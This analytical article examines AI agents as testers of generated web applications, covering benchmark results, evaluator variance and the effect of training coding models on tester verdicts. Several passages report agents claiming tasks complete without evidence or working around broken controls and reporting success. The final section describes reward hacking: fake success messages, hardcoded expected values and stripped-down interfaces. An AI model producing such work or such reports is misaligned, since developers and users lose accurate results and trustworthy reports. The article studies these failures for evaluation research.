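| Opens a basket with two $10 items and sees a total of $20 | The total ignores quantities, which are both 1 in the sample data | Changing a quantity to 3 |
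| Adds a note and sees it in the list | The note exists only until the page reloads | Reloading the page |
| Clicks "Download report" and answers that the report downloaded | The button does nothing | Looking for the file |

The agent read the screen correctly in every case except the download, where it had no evidence for its answer. Whether the agent is at fault for the other YES verdicts depends on the test case. If the expected result is only that a success message appears, YES is the correct verdict even if the feature is broken. A better evaluator model would give the same verdict unless it checked more than the test required.

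Real applications have similar faults. *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected defects from public bug reports on Android apps. In one app, a user can create a file, write in it, save it and return to the main screen to find the folder empty, even though every step seemed to succeed. Another app stores a longitude of −2.97794 as 2.97794, which puts Liverpool in the North Sea. An agent that checked only whether "Liverpool" had appeared in the list of places would pass the feature.

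### Reach, trigger, recognize

*GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao et al., 2026) divides finding a defect into three stages. The agent has to reach the part of the application where the defect can appear, trigger it with the right interaction, and recognize that the result is wrong. In the staff directory, the agent reaches the defect by opening the search page and triggers it by searching for a second name. It recognizes the defect if it notices that Ana Garcia is the wrong person.

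Their benchmark has 508 known defects in 61 Android apps. The agent receives a task that leads toward a defect, such as opening a settings page, but the task mentions neither the defect nor the correct behavior. These are the average shares of defects that got through each stage in a single attempt:

| Type of system | Reached | Triggered | Recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex | 93.7% | 85.7% | 51.4% |
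| General models | 85.4% | 75.5% | 36.5% |
| Models trained to operate interfaces | 48.9% | 40.3% | 4.2% |

The models trained specifically to operate interfaces did worst, but they are much smaller than most of the others, so their training may not be the reason. For the other two groups, the largest loss comes at the last stage, where the agent has the faulty behavior in front of it but doesn't report it.

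The middle column makes triggering look easier than it is, because about half of the defects are visual, such as garbled text, and need no trigger beyond reaching the right screen. The published percentages for Codex, running GPT-6-Astra, imply that it reached 227 of the 244 defects that do need an interaction, triggered 184 and recognized 130. Of the 114 it missed, it never reached 17, reached but didn't trigger 43, and triggered but didn't recognize 54.

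Codex recognized 61% of defects in navigation but only 45% of defects in the final outcome of a task. In a stock-market app, for example, choosing Chinese changes the language indicator from EN to ZH but leaves the headlines in English. A tester that checked only the indicator would conclude that the setting works.

Chen and colleagues also describe three attempts at installing a game. Claude Opus 5.5 on its own started the installation and assumed it had succeeded. Claude Code running a DeepSeek model opened the list of downloads and mistook an unrelated one for the game. Claude Code running Opus 5.5 compared the download with the game it had chosen and noticed they didn't match. The agent therefore had to both look for evidence and remember what that evidence should show.

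### When the agent blames itself

An agent produces false passes when it habitually attributes failures to its own mistakes, and false fails when it attributes them too readily to the application.

Gao and colleagues describe two ways GUI agents fail to report bugs. Developers train most of these agents to finish tasks, so an agent that clicks a broken button may look for another way to reach its goal and never mention the button. For example, the "Clear Completed" button in one to-do app doesn't remove completed tasks. An agent could delete those tasks one by one, end with the expected list, and report success. An agent may also notice that something went wrong but assume it clicked in the wrong place.

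Letting an agent try another route when its first attempt fails is a sensible way to avoid rejecting features that work, but it can also hide a broken control. A test case can guard against this by naming the control the agent must use, as long as its author knows which controls the application will have.

The benchmark in *GUITester* has 143 tasks that lead to 26 real defects. The best existing agent tested, the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, identified the defect in 16.7% of tasks in one attempt and in 27.0% within three. Another model tried twice to open a page about Bitcoin donations, got no response, and reported the task complete without checking whether the page had loaded.

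Their remedy is to have different agents operate the app and judge the result. One agent operates the app. A second checks the screen after each action and stops the run if something unexpected happens, without deciding why. A third reviews the earlier steps and the marked position of each click, then decides whether the operating agent or the app caused the problem. A planning agent also adds checks that the task didn't ask for, such as entering special characters in a search box. With the same small model operating the app, this system identified the defect in 28.1% of tasks in one attempt and 47.9% in three.

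The separate judges also raise false alarms. In one case, the system waited three seconds for an article to load, tried again, and reported a working link as broken. In another, it clicked on "UFC" in a sports app, landed in the section on mixed martial arts, and reported a navigation error because it failed to associate the UFC with that sport.

Chen and colleagues got a much larger improvement from a similar change. When they added a defect-checking component to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the share of defects it recognized rose from 7.5% to 57.0%. That is slightly more than the 54.9% it had triggered without the component, so the two runs can't be strictly comparable. Still, a gain this large suggests that much of the weakness is in the judging, and that a developer can improve the judging without retraining the model that clicks.

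### Testing without expected results

*GUITAR-Bench* gives the agent a running web application and up to 300 actions but no test cases, so the agent has to decide what to try and what should happen. The benchmark has 95 planted defects across 20 applications, of which ten are open-source projects and ten are AI-written imitations of commercial products such as Gmail.

To make the defects realistic, the team drew 26 recurring patterns from 3,595 candidate bug fixes in open-source projects. A model then wrote similar defects into the 20 applications. Software ran the same steps on a clean copy and a faulty copy of each application, and a defect qualified only if the symptom appeared in the faulty copy. People then checked 103 defects and kept 95.

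The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, found 72.6% of the defects. Six models in a simpler set-up, which gave them recent screenshots and a place to keep notes, found between 6.3% and 42.1%. Opus 5.5 was also the best of these six, so the surrounding software alone made a difference of about 30 points. In both set-ups, Opus triggered over 80% of the defects it reached, but it recognized 87% of the triggered defects in Claude Code and only 62% in the simpler set-up.

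Claude Code reached 90 of the 95 defects, triggered 79 and reported 69. Letting it take 500 actions instead of 300 added only 3.2 points. It found defects deep in an application about as often as those near the entry page. It did worse when the symptom appeared only on a later screen, finding four of these eight defects (50%) compared with 75% of the rest. With so few defects, finding one more or one fewer would change the 50% by 12.5 points.

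The simpler agents sometimes missed bugs that were visible in their own tests. One agent clicked on a contact called Alex John, landed in a conversation with Taylor, and typed "Hello Taylor!" Another tested a Roman numeral converter with the number 421, got CDXX (420), and noted that the converter worked normally. A third created an item in a dialog box that should have closed afterwards. When the box stayed open, the agent decided that it must be meant for creating several items in a row.

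None of the six simpler agents found the defects in which a control is wrongly enabled or disabled. In one application the "Create" button turns grey as soon as the user types in the search box. To notice this defect, an agent has to type a search and then look at a button unrelated to searching, and hardly any of them did.

A test case specifies much of what *GUITAR-Bench* leaves the agent to work out, so the 27.4% that Claude Code missed should not be read as the false-pass rate of a benchmark tester. If the test case includes converting 421 and gives CDXXI as the expected result, the agent only has to compare two short strings. Naming Alex John as the expected recipient would probably also have prevented the message to Taylor.

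Triggering a fault is still difficult, but that job now falls to the test's author instead of the agent. If the author never thinks to combine a search with the "Create" button, no agent will find the fault by following the test. Recognizing a fault also remains difficult when the expected result is vague, as in "the form works correctly".

### Does a checklist solve the problem?

*WebTestBench* measures how much a written checklist helps. People tested 100 applications built with Lovable against 1,750 checklist items, and 448 of the items failed. When AI agents had to write their own checklists and run the tests, none of the ten models found more than 33.3% of the defects on average. Four of the models then received the human checklist, and the share they found rose to between 30.4% and 63.4%, so even the best one missed more than a third of the defects.

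The paper attributes some of the misses to a "default-correctness bias", meaning that the agent passes a feature when it has seen no explicit sign of a fault. A stricter agent could equally answer NO given the same lack of evidence. GPT-5.1 found 63.4% of the defects, but only 47.0% of the failures it reported were real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found fewer defects (47.4%), but more of its reported failures were real (61.0%).

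With the checklist, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 72.6% of the violated constraints, such as a form that accepts an empty required field, but only 32.3% of the defects in ordinary functions. The agent can test a constraint by trying something forbidden and checking whether the application blocks it, whereas an ordinary function may take several steps, any of which could be faulty.

These miss rates are far higher than in the *EvoWeb* audit, where the tester gave a full pass to 17 of 88 faulty features. The *WebTestBench* agents used older models, worked through the whole checklist in one session, and were told not to use screenshots. The people who checked the agents' work operated the applications themselves, while the *EvoWeb* engineers mostly worked from recordings. The true rate for a current benchmark tester may lie between the two, but neither study shows where.

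### Linking values across pages

*WebTestPilot* targets faults that no single screen reveals. Suppose a test adds a product to a shopping cart, and the expected result is "the product is now in the cart". An agent can check this by looking for the product's name. But the person who wrote the test also expects the other items to stay in the cart, the price to match the product page, and the subtotal to rise by the right amount.

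The system first splits a plain-language requirement into steps, each with a starting condition, an action and an expected outcome. For each step, a language model defines the kinds of data involved. For example, a product has a title, a price and a quantity, and a cart has a list of products. The system also records earlier pages and recognizes when the agent returns to one, so it can compare the cart before and after the purchase.

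The model then writes the expectation as an assertion, a short piece of code that must come out true. For the cart, one part of the assertion is

new subtotal = old subtotal + price × quantity

In a hypothetical case, a cart contains a $20 book and the agent adds one $80 camera. The page lists both items but shows a subtotal of $80. A tester that checked only for the camera's name would answer YES. The assertion requires a subtotal of 20 + 80 × 1 = 100, so it fails.

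A model still reads the prices from the page and chooses what to assert, and it can get either wrong. But ordinary code makes the final comparison, so $80 doesn't pass just because it is close to the expected price.

The team tested the system on four open-source web applications with 100 requirements, planting one bug per requirement. The system found 96% of the bugs, and 96% of its bug reports were correct. PinATA, an earlier agent that keeps its notes as free text, found 69% of the bugs, and only 26% of its reports were correct.

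This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of formal assertions, because PinATA also had trouble operating the applications. In a separate test without planted bugs, PinATA completed 8% of the test sequences, while *WebTestPilot* completed 99%. An agent that often fails to operate the application will report many bugs that don't exist, no matter how it checks its results.

In a smaller test on 23 real bugs, *WebTestPilot* found 22 and PinATA found 15. Of the seven PinATA misses that the paper explains, it attributes one to missing information from an earlier page, two to a misread requirement, and four to false statements by the checking agent about crowded pages. So linking values across pages was the decisive advantage in only one of the seven.

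The method also assumes that the requirements are complete. The model added the assertion about the subtotal, which was not in the original test, so it can fill in some of what people take for granted. It can't do this reliably for a rule that only the customer knows, such as free delivery for orders over $50.

### What an exact value proves

Good test cases may already prevent many false passes. When a test has fixed starting records and an exact expected answer, as many *EvoWeb* tests do, a broken page is unlikely to show the right figure by luck. In the earlier example of five orders with one canceled, the right figure was $145.

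A pass is stronger evidence when the test requires an exact total, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of all generated applications calculate the total correctly, and that the agent always reads the screen correctly. If the test accepts any plausible total and 60% of the broken applications pass, a pass will be right only 63% of the time. If the test requires the correct total, $145, and only 1% of the broken applications show that figure, a pass will be right 99% of the time.

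The reply is good, and it explains why a tester that misses many defects when exploring freely can do much better on a well-written test. But the pass is strong evidence only for the value that the test checked. It doesn't show that the total will be right after someone adds a sixth order, cancels one or reloads the page. A page with the number 145 written into its code would also pass, and a coding model trained on the same tests could have learned to write such a page. Changing an order and checking the new total would take a few more actions and rule out the fixed number.

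### Why false passes stay hidden

A developer who sees a NO will usually open the application to find out what went wrong, and will soon discover if the feature works after all. Nobody has the same reason to check a YES, and automated rechecking can skip passes too, as DiagEval always does. A false pass may therefore go unnoticed until a customer finds it.

Human audits check passes as well as fails, but a random sample of ordinary runs contains few subtle defects. Suppose an audit covers 200 test runs, 90% of the features work, and a quarter of the broken ones have faults that are hard to notice. The sample will contain about 20 broken features, five of them with subtle faults. If the tester passes all five, its agreement with people falls by only 2.5 percentage points. Even if it catches all five, that is too few cases to rule out a true miss rate as high as about 45% on subtle faults.

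Even this assumes that the auditors notice all five, and they may not if they follow the same steps as the agent.

Planted defects avoid this problem because the researchers know which defects exist. In *GUITAR-Bench*, all seven agents missed the same 18 defects, so checking one agent's passes by running the others would not have exposed any of them. The six agents in the simpler set-up together found 53 defects, most of which Claude Code also found, while Claude Code alone found 69.

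## Does repeating the evaluation, or changing the evaluator model, change the score?

Repeating the evaluation and changing the evaluator model can both change the score. When the same tester retests the same applications, individual verdicts flip, but the total usually stays within a few points. A different evaluator model can lower the average score by a fifth and still rank the coding models in almost the same order. The score also changes if the coding model rebuilds the application from the same request, often by more than retesting does.

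All three produce a second score for the same model, so they are easy to confuse:

| | What stays the same | What can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Test again** | The application, the tests and the evaluator model | The evaluator's random choices, loading times, data left over from earlier tests |
| **Change the evaluator model** | The application and the tests | All of the above, plus how the new model navigates, reads the screen and applies the expected result |
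| **Build again** | The request, the tests and the evaluator model | Everything in the first row, plus whatever the coding model does differently |

### Testing the same application again

A model's output is normally partly random, so an agent can click different buttons on identical screens. The screens may also differ between runs. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), which studied agents that operate a desktop computer, compared clean restarts one minute apart and found differences even in the first screenshot. Clocks, notifications and loading times vary, and the agent chooses each action from the latest screenshot, so a small difference can change what it does next. In one pair of runs, the first four steps were the same, the fifth differed, and the final scores were opposite. A browser test has no desktop clock in view, but the page can still be half loaded when the software takes the screenshot.

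Tran and colleagues measured how much scores on *Vibe Code Bench* change when the evaluation is repeated. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test the same six applications from each of three coding models five times, without changing the applications between runs. The standard error of the average score was 0.99 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro's applications, 1.16 for GPT-5.2's and 3.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's. If these are standard errors over the five runs, a single run would typically differ from the average by about 2 to 7 points (√5 times the standard error). The full test set has 50 applications, so the errors should average out better there, leaving a single run off by perhaps 1 or 2 points.

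The overall score can stay the same when an evaluation is repeated, even if many individual verdicts change. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can operate individual interface components, ran the same 278 tasks twice with GPT-5 mini working from screenshots. The agent passed 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. About 24 of the roughly 132 tasks that failed in the first run passed in the second, and about 24 that had passed then failed. If a tester varies this much, a developer who runs it again will get a different list of failures.

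Repeating the evaluation can also reverse a close ranking. In *GUITAR-Bench*, where the applications and their planted defects are fixed, a DeepSeek agent found more defects than a GLM agent when each ran once, but the GLM agent found more on average over four runs.

### Consistently wrong

A tester can be consistent and still wrong every time. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (Salva and Taguelmimt, 2025) defines soundness and consistency separately for tests written in plain language.

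A test case is unsound if it can reject a correct application. This definition covers only false fails, so a test that passed everything would be sound. Salva and Taguelmimt argue that any plain-language test run by an AI agent is unsound, because the wording may be ambiguous and the agent may make mistakes. They therefore propose a weaker standard that lets a test reject a correct application only in rare circumstances. In practice, they require the agent to carry out each type of step correctly more than 93.32% of the time, a threshold known in industrial quality control as three sigma.

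That is a low bar for a test with many steps. If an agent gets each step right 93.32% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without an error only half the time. At 98% per step, it will do so 82% of the time.

Execution consistency is how far repeated runs of a test give the same outcome. Salva and Taguelmimt estimate it from p, the agent's probability of performing a type of step correctly:

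σ = √(p(1 − p)), consistency = 1 − 2σ

An agent that always succeeds has p = 1, so σ is 0 and its consistency is 1. An agent that always fails has p = 0 and also gets a consistency of 1. This is right for a measure of predictability, but it means that a high consistency score doesn't show that an agent is accurate. At p = 0.5, σ is 0.5 and consistency is 0. The score for a whole test case is the average of the scores of its steps.

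One study tested eight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, with 20 runs each. Only Llama 3.1 70B met the study's threshold on every type of step, with average accuracies of at least 98%. Qwen 3 14B's results were highly consistent, but they included consistent failures on some tests. The websites weren't known to have faults, so the experiments provide little evidence about false passes.

Some of the inconsistency came from ambiguous wording in the tests. One assertion was that the term "Course" is present four times. Some models checked for exactly four occurrences and others for at least four, and the same model could switch between the two from one run to the next. Clearer wording would make such a test more repeatable without changing the agent.

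### Clicks that fail silently

Salva and Taguelmimt also added a check before each action that the page has the element the agent needs, and checks afterwards that the page has changed and that the agent reported success. If a check fails, the verdict is Inconclusive instead of Fail, so the agent's failure to reach a feature doesn't automatically count against the application.

These checks miss an agent that clicks the wrong link, lands on the wrong page and reports success. Because the page changed, the test continues from there, and a later assertion fails for no apparent reason. In a November 2026 follow-up, Bardet and colleagues call this a silent failure.

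To fix this, they have a second, trusted agent perform the same action from the same starting page. The software compares the two resulting pages. If they are equivalent, the test continues from the first agent's page. Otherwise, the software records a navigation error and continues from the trusted agent's page, so one wrong click doesn't spoil the measurement of every later step.

They applied this to 11 models of 3 to 27 billion parameters, with Llama 3.3 70B as the trusted agent. Measurements without the check differed from those with it by up to 44%. The largest difference was in navigation by Qwen2.5 3B, which had seemed good at navigation in the earlier study. They also split the work into five jobs (clicking, filling in fields, checking readiness for each of these, and judging assertions) and found that a model could do well at one and badly at another. Mistral Nemo 12B, for example,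 always succeeded at filling in fields and checking readiness but was weaker at the rest.

The check is meant to measure models before deciding which jobs to give them. It could also be run during every test, but that would mean paying for a larger model at each step, and two agents that click the same wrong link would still agree, so the check would miss the error.

### Changing the evaluator model

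*EvoWeb* provides the most thorough test of a change in evaluator. Nukrai and colleagues re-evaluated the applications of eight coding models with three other evaluator models. These are the resulting Grades for the top five and the average for all eight:

| Evaluator model | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT 5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (default) | 0.694 | 0.684 | 0.622 | 0.608 | 0.607 | 0.579 |
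| GPT 5.6 Terra | 0.703 | 0.638 | 0.578 | 0.582 | 0.616 | 0.556 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.620 | 0.575 | 0.562 | 0.593 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.582 | 0.529 | 0.461 | 0.501 | 0.489 | 0.457 |

Eight models form 28 pairs, and each alternative evaluator reverses the order of only two or three. All the reversals are among the models ranked third to fifth by the default evaluator, which gives them Grades within 0.015 of each other. Still, GPT 5.6 Sol drops from third place to fifth under two of the alternatives. Fable 5 ranks first under every evaluator, but its lead over Kimi K3 ranges from a negligible 0.010 to 0.065.

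The large drop in the average may be partly due to how Grade works. It imagines users with different levels of tolerance, each of whom gives up after the first request that scores below their limit, and then averages the results over all limits from 0 to 1. An early failure therefore costs credit for later requests too. If a_r is the score on request r and m_{r−1} is the lowest score on any earlier request (1 if there is none), then over ten requests

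Grade = (a₁m₀ + a₂m₁ + … + a₁₀m₉) / 10

If an application is perfect but the evaluator wrongly fails one of the five tests for the second request, that request scores 0.8 and the Grade falls from 1 to 0.82. The same mistake on the tenth request would lower the Grade only to 0.98. A simple average of test scores would be 0.98 in both cases, so a slightly stricter evaluator can lower the Grade much more than it lowers the pass rate.

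The evaluators in *Vibe Code Bench* differ far more. Tran and colleagues compared the four models from their human audit and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 agreed on 87.8% of the substeps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each of them on about 86%. GPT-5.2, which also matched human testers poorly, agreed with the other three on only 33.1 to 38.8%. It may have marked nearly every substep as failed, in which case it would agree with the others only on substeps they also marked as failed.

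The two Sonnets still disagreed on about one substep in eight, despite being consecutive versions. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. To tell how much, we would also need to know how often Sonnet 4.5 gives the same verdict when the evaluation is repeated.

He and colleagues changed the evaluator for the full-stack sites in *Vision2Web* and found almost no difference overall:

| Model that built the sites | GLM-4.6V | GPT-5-Mini |
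|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0 | 19.1 |
| Average | 31.4 | 31.7 |

The averages match so well partly because the best model's 2-point drop nearly cancels the other two models' gains. The order is also the same, but these models are at least 10 points apart, so only a very different evaluator could have reversed it. We can therefore be more confident that large gaps will survive a change of evaluator, but we learn little about models with close scores.

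### Why rankings hold when scores move

Suppose a tester passes a share s of the working features and a share f of the broken ones. If a share w of all features work, the measured pass rate is

f + (s − f) × w

If an evaluator passes working features at a higher rate (s) than broken ones (f), and both rates are the same for every coding model, the model with more working features always gets the higher score. Switching to another evaluator that meets these conditions can shift all the scores and widen or narrow the gaps between them, but it can't change the order.

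Two coding models whose features work 60% and 70% of the time would score about 65% and 73% with a tester that passes 96% of working features (s) and 19% of broken ones (f), the rates from the *EvoWeb* audit. If the tester passed only 70% of working features, as UI-TARS-1.5 did in its own audit, and still passed 19% of broken ones, the models would score 50% and 55%. The ranking would stay the same, but the scores would be more than 15 points lower and the gap would shrink from 8 points to 5.

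The order can change if an evaluator has more trouble with one model's designs than with another's. Suppose the better coding model often puts its controls inside menus, and the second tester often doesn't open them and so passes only 55% of that model's working features. The better model's score then falls to 44%, below the other's 50%. Even if a ranking is stable in one study, it may not be stable for a new coding model that designs interfaces differently, particularly if its score is close to a rival's.

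### Does an evaluator favor its own family?

Language models that judge text sometimes prefer their own writing, and *EvoWeb*'s default evaluator, Sonnet 4.6, grades four Anthropic models, including itself. If it favored them, they should lose more than the other models when another company's model takes over. The published Grades imply the opposite:

| Change from Sonnet 4.6 to | Average change, four Anthropic models | Average change, four others |
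|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Terra | −0.005 | −0.042 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | −0.035 | −0.057 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −0.099 | −0.146 |

OpenAI's evaluator doesn't favor OpenAI's models either. Under GPT 5.6 Terra, the two GPT models' scores fall by 0.044 and 0.042, compared with an average fall of 0.023 across all eight models. The GLM model's score also falls more than average under GLM's evaluator. Nukrai and colleagues likewise report no self-preference, noting that Sonnet 4.6 ranks fifth when it is the evaluator and third under two of the other evaluators. The Qwen evaluator can't be checked this way because none of the eight coding models is a Qwen model.

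This may be because *EvoWeb* tests require little subjective judgment. Different evaluators will probably agree on whether an order total is $145. The result could easily be different for a benchmark in which evaluators rate design quality.

### Building the application again

Nukrai and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times for seven coding models. In each run, the model built all its applications from scratch and the default evaluator tested them. The standard deviations of the Grade were:

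| Model | Average Grade | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

These figures mix two kinds of variation, because both the applications and the test runs were new each time. A standard deviation of 0.043 could mean that GPT 5.6 Luna is an erratic programmer, that its applications are hard to judge consistently, or some of each. Three runs are also too few to measure a standard deviation well. (The paper uses the population formula, which divides by three. The usual formula for a sample divides by two and would make each figure about 22% larger.)

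Tran and colleagues tried to separate the variation that comes from generating the applications from the variation that comes from testing them. They re-tested unchanged applications, and also had each of the three coding models build the same six applications five times, testing each build once. The standard errors were 3.47 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.95 for GPT-5.2 and 5.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They attribute 92.5%, 92.1% and 73.5% of the variance, respectively, to generation.

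The last of those shares is probably too high. It was calculated by dividing the variance of the new builds by the sum of both variances, 25 / (25 + 9). But the evaluator also tested each new build, so the 25 already includes the evaluator's noise. Subtracting this noise gives (25 − 9) / 25, or 64%. The same correction hardly changes the other two shares. Generation is still the larger source of variance for all three models, but the evaluator may account for about a third of the variance for Claude Sonnet 4.6's applications.

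Gemini 3.1 Pro's score depended heavily on which build was tested. Its original applications, tested five times without changes, averaged 37.6%, but its five new builds of the same six requests averaged 19.4%. Re-testing only the original applications would have given a very stable score almost twice as high as the model's typical performance on those requests.

The repeated tests in *EvoWeb* also mix changes in the application with changes in the evaluator's judgment, because the coding model changes the application between the two runs. On the second run, 94.8% of YES verdicts but only 58.6% of PARTIAL verdicts stayed the same, and 29.0% of NO verdicts improved. Repeating the tests on an unchanged copy as well would separate the two kinds of change.

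Even many repeated builds wouldn't show how much the scores depend on which requests were chosen. *GUITAR-Bench* estimates this for its own scores by recalculating the results 10,000 times, each time with 20 applications drawn at random from its 20, with repeats allowed. Claude Code with Opus stayed clearly ahead, but differences among the lower-scoring agents were too uncertain to rank them firmly.

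### When the benchmark gets a new evaluator

*Vision2Web* plans to update its evaluator models every quarter. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, and providers may withdraw old ones. But if a coding model scores 50 in March and its successor scores 56 in June, the successor may be better or the new evaluator may be more lenient.

The *Vision2Web* leaderboard deals with this by dividing results into seasons, each with a named evaluator, so scores within a season are comparable. Entrants submit the code their models wrote, and the maintainers calculate the official scores. Having the code also lets them run a new evaluator on old entries.

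Vals AI changed how it grades *Vibe Code Bench* on November 23, 2026, according to its *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026). It switched to a newer evaluator model, corrected or removed faulty test steps, and added a second model that reviews each failed check and overturns the failure if the recorded evidence doesn't support it. It also began to require every substep of a workflow to succeed, where 90% had been enough. It then re-graded the existing applications without rebuilding them, and all the scores fell.

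Vals AI attributes the fall to the stricter pass rule, which is plausible. If a workflow has ten substeps, each with an independent 95% chance of passing, it has a 91% chance of passing under the old rule and a 60% chance under the new one. The second model can only raise scores, because it rechecks only failures, as DiagEval does. Because all the changes were introduced together, the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

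Comparing scores across the two versions would be misleading, because it could suggest that coding models had got worse. Vals AI's *Claude Sonnet 5* lists a score of 86.90% for that model from before the change. On December 3, a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, led under the new rules with 83.52%.

### What to fix and record

Several settings can change a verdict even if the application and the test case stay the same:

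| Setting | How it can change a verdict |
|---|---|
| Evaluator model version | A provider puts a newer model behind the same general name |
| Prompt | A new instruction makes the agent stricter about partial results |
| Browser version | A date picker looks different and the agent can't operate it |
| Viewport | A narrower window hides the navigation links behind a menu icon |
| Step budget | The agent needs 12 actions but may take only 10 |
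| Seed data | An order left over from an earlier test changes the total |
| Clock | A test books a room for a date that has now passed, and the site rightly refuses |

Tran and colleagues publish most of their evaluator's settings. It used a 1920×1200 window, up to 100 steps per workflow, and a 90-second limit for each model response. They left the settings that control the model's randomness at the provider's defaults, which the provider could change. He and colleagues give the dated version of their second evaluator, GPT-5-Mini-2025-08-07, which identifies the model more precisely than "GPT-5 Mini" alone.

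Data and dates need more care because they change without anyone editing a setting. Chen and colleagues restore each app's data and the relevant system settings before every run. Nukrai and colleagues keep the starting records fixed and don't allow features that depend on the current date. The *Vision2Web* prompt includes the current time, which can help the agent fill in a date but also changes the input on every run.

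Benchmark developers also need to keep the generated applications. Tran and colleagues publish theirs with records of how the models built them, so anyone can run a different evaluator on the same applications.

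## What happens when models are trained or selected on the tester's verdicts?

Developers also use a tester's verdicts to improve applications. A coding agent can use them to revise its work, a program can keep whichever version scored best, and a laboratory can train a model to earn higher scores. All of these methods favor whatever the tester accepts, including what it accepts by mistake, so a tester accurate enough to compare models may still work poorly for improving them.

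Suppose 30% of a model's attempts at a feature work, and the tester passes 96% of working attempts and 19% of broken ones, as in the *EvoWeb* audit. A single attempt then passes about 42% of the time, 12 points above the true rate. If the model makes up to ten independent attempts and keeps the first that passes, almost every feature will have a passing version, but only about 68% of those versions will work. Selection is worth doing because it more than doubles the share of working features, but the measured pass rate is then about 32 points above that share.

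Training can go further because it changes what the model writes. In a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model answers the same request several times, and training makes the above-average answers more likely:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose one version of a save button stores the data and another only shows a success message. If the tester passes both, they get the same reward, and training favors both over a button that does nothing. A weak model may find the fake version easier to write, so the tester's false passes could become much more common than an audit of ordinary applications would suggest.

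False fails also affect training by penalizing working features that the agent can't find or operate. The model might learn to label its buttons clearly, which would help people as well, or to avoid sliders, which might not help them.

### WebGen-Agent

*WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren et al., 2025) presents a coding agent that uses scores for revision, selection and training. The agent writes code, starts the site, and sends a screenshot of the landing page to a vision-language model, which suggests changes and scores the appearance from 0 to 5. Once the coding agent judges the appearance acceptable, it writes instructions for a GUI agent to test the site. The test gets a score from 1 to 5, with suggestions if something failed. The cycle repeats until the site passes or the coding agent reaches 20 steps. The software then keeps the version with the highest GUI score, using the screenshot score to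 break ties.

(The published prompt for grading the test run has yes and no the wrong way round, so a site would pass if the run revealed a flaw. The example runs come out correctly, so this may be only a misprint.)

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system scored 51.9% on *WebGen-Bench*, compared with 26.4% for the same model in Bolt.diy. DeepSeek-V3 gained even more, but mostly not from the tester:

| Set-up with DeepSeek-V3 | Score |
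|---|---|
| Bolt.diy | 20.8% |
| WebGen-Agent with error messages only | 45.9% |
| Adding screenshot feedback | 46.6% |
| Adding GUI-agent feedback | 49.9% |
| Adding a return to an earlier version after repeated errors | 51.2% |
| Adding selection of the best version | 52.6% |

GUI-agent feedback added 3.3 points, or about 21 of the 647 test cases, and selecting the best version added 1.4 points. The smaller gain could easily be noise, because the score moved between 51.2% and 53.3% without a clear trend when Lu and colleagues varied the step limit between 10 and 20.

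For training, the reward at each step is the sum of the screenshot and GUI scores. The team first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on about 700 runs by DeepSeek-V3, which raised its benchmark score from 12.4% to 38.9%. Reinforcement learning on 500 requests then raised it to 45.4%. The score on functional tests alone rose from 23.5% to 30.7% during reinforcement learning, so the gain wasn't just in appearance. Oddly, rewarding only the GUI score gave 40.4% overall, hardly more than the 40.2% from rewarding only the screenshot score.

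Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct supplied the training feedback and then scored the functional tests in *WebGen-Bench*. The training requests came from a separate set, but applications with the kinds of faults Qwen tends to overlook could have earned credit in both training and testing. *WebGen-R1* (2026) likewise used one version of GPT-4o for both training and evaluation, to reduce cost.

Lu and colleagues tried GPT-4o as the source of feedback for DeepSeek-V3. The final score was 52.1% instead of 52.6%, so getting feedback from the model that would later grade it did not raise DeepSeek-V3's score. This experiment covered only revision and selection, and the paper has no such comparison for the models trained on the scores.

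Human reviewers also judged about 90 to 92% of the GUI scores accurate, but they worked from recorded runs, so this check has the same weakness as the *EvoWeb* audit. It also included no sites built by the models trained on the scores, the models most likely to have learned to exploit the tester.

### VisRL

Tsai and colleagues' VisRL method trains small models with a composite reward that weights a screenshot's appearance at 0.6, interaction tests at 0.3, and simple code checks at 0.1. The model writes three versions for each request, and training uses only the one with the highest reward.

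After this training, Qwen2.5 14B's score on ordinary web pages in *WebUIProof* rose from 26.08% to 41.80%. Much of the gain came from fewer build failures. The build-failure rate fell from 56.25% to 36.10%, which alone would have raised the score to about 38%. Among pages that built, the score rose from about 60% to 65%.

Training with a reward based on screenshots, without interaction tests, had already reached 38.79%. The pages that built under that reward scored about 66%, slightly more than those that built under the full reward. The interaction tests therefore seem to have helped mainly by getting more pages to build, although the extra pages may have been harder.

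When the team rewarded interaction tests alone, the model tended to produce minimal but working interfaces. The scoring rule probably explains why. During training, a vision model looks at the finished page and proposes actions for the controls it finds there. The interaction score is then

successful actions / total actions

If the tester tries every control once, a page with only two buttons, both working, scores 1, while a page with ten controls, eight of which work, scores 0.8. Leaving out a difficult feature therefore doesn't lower the score. Success is also loosely defined, because an action can count if an important element changes, even if the change isn't what the user wanted.

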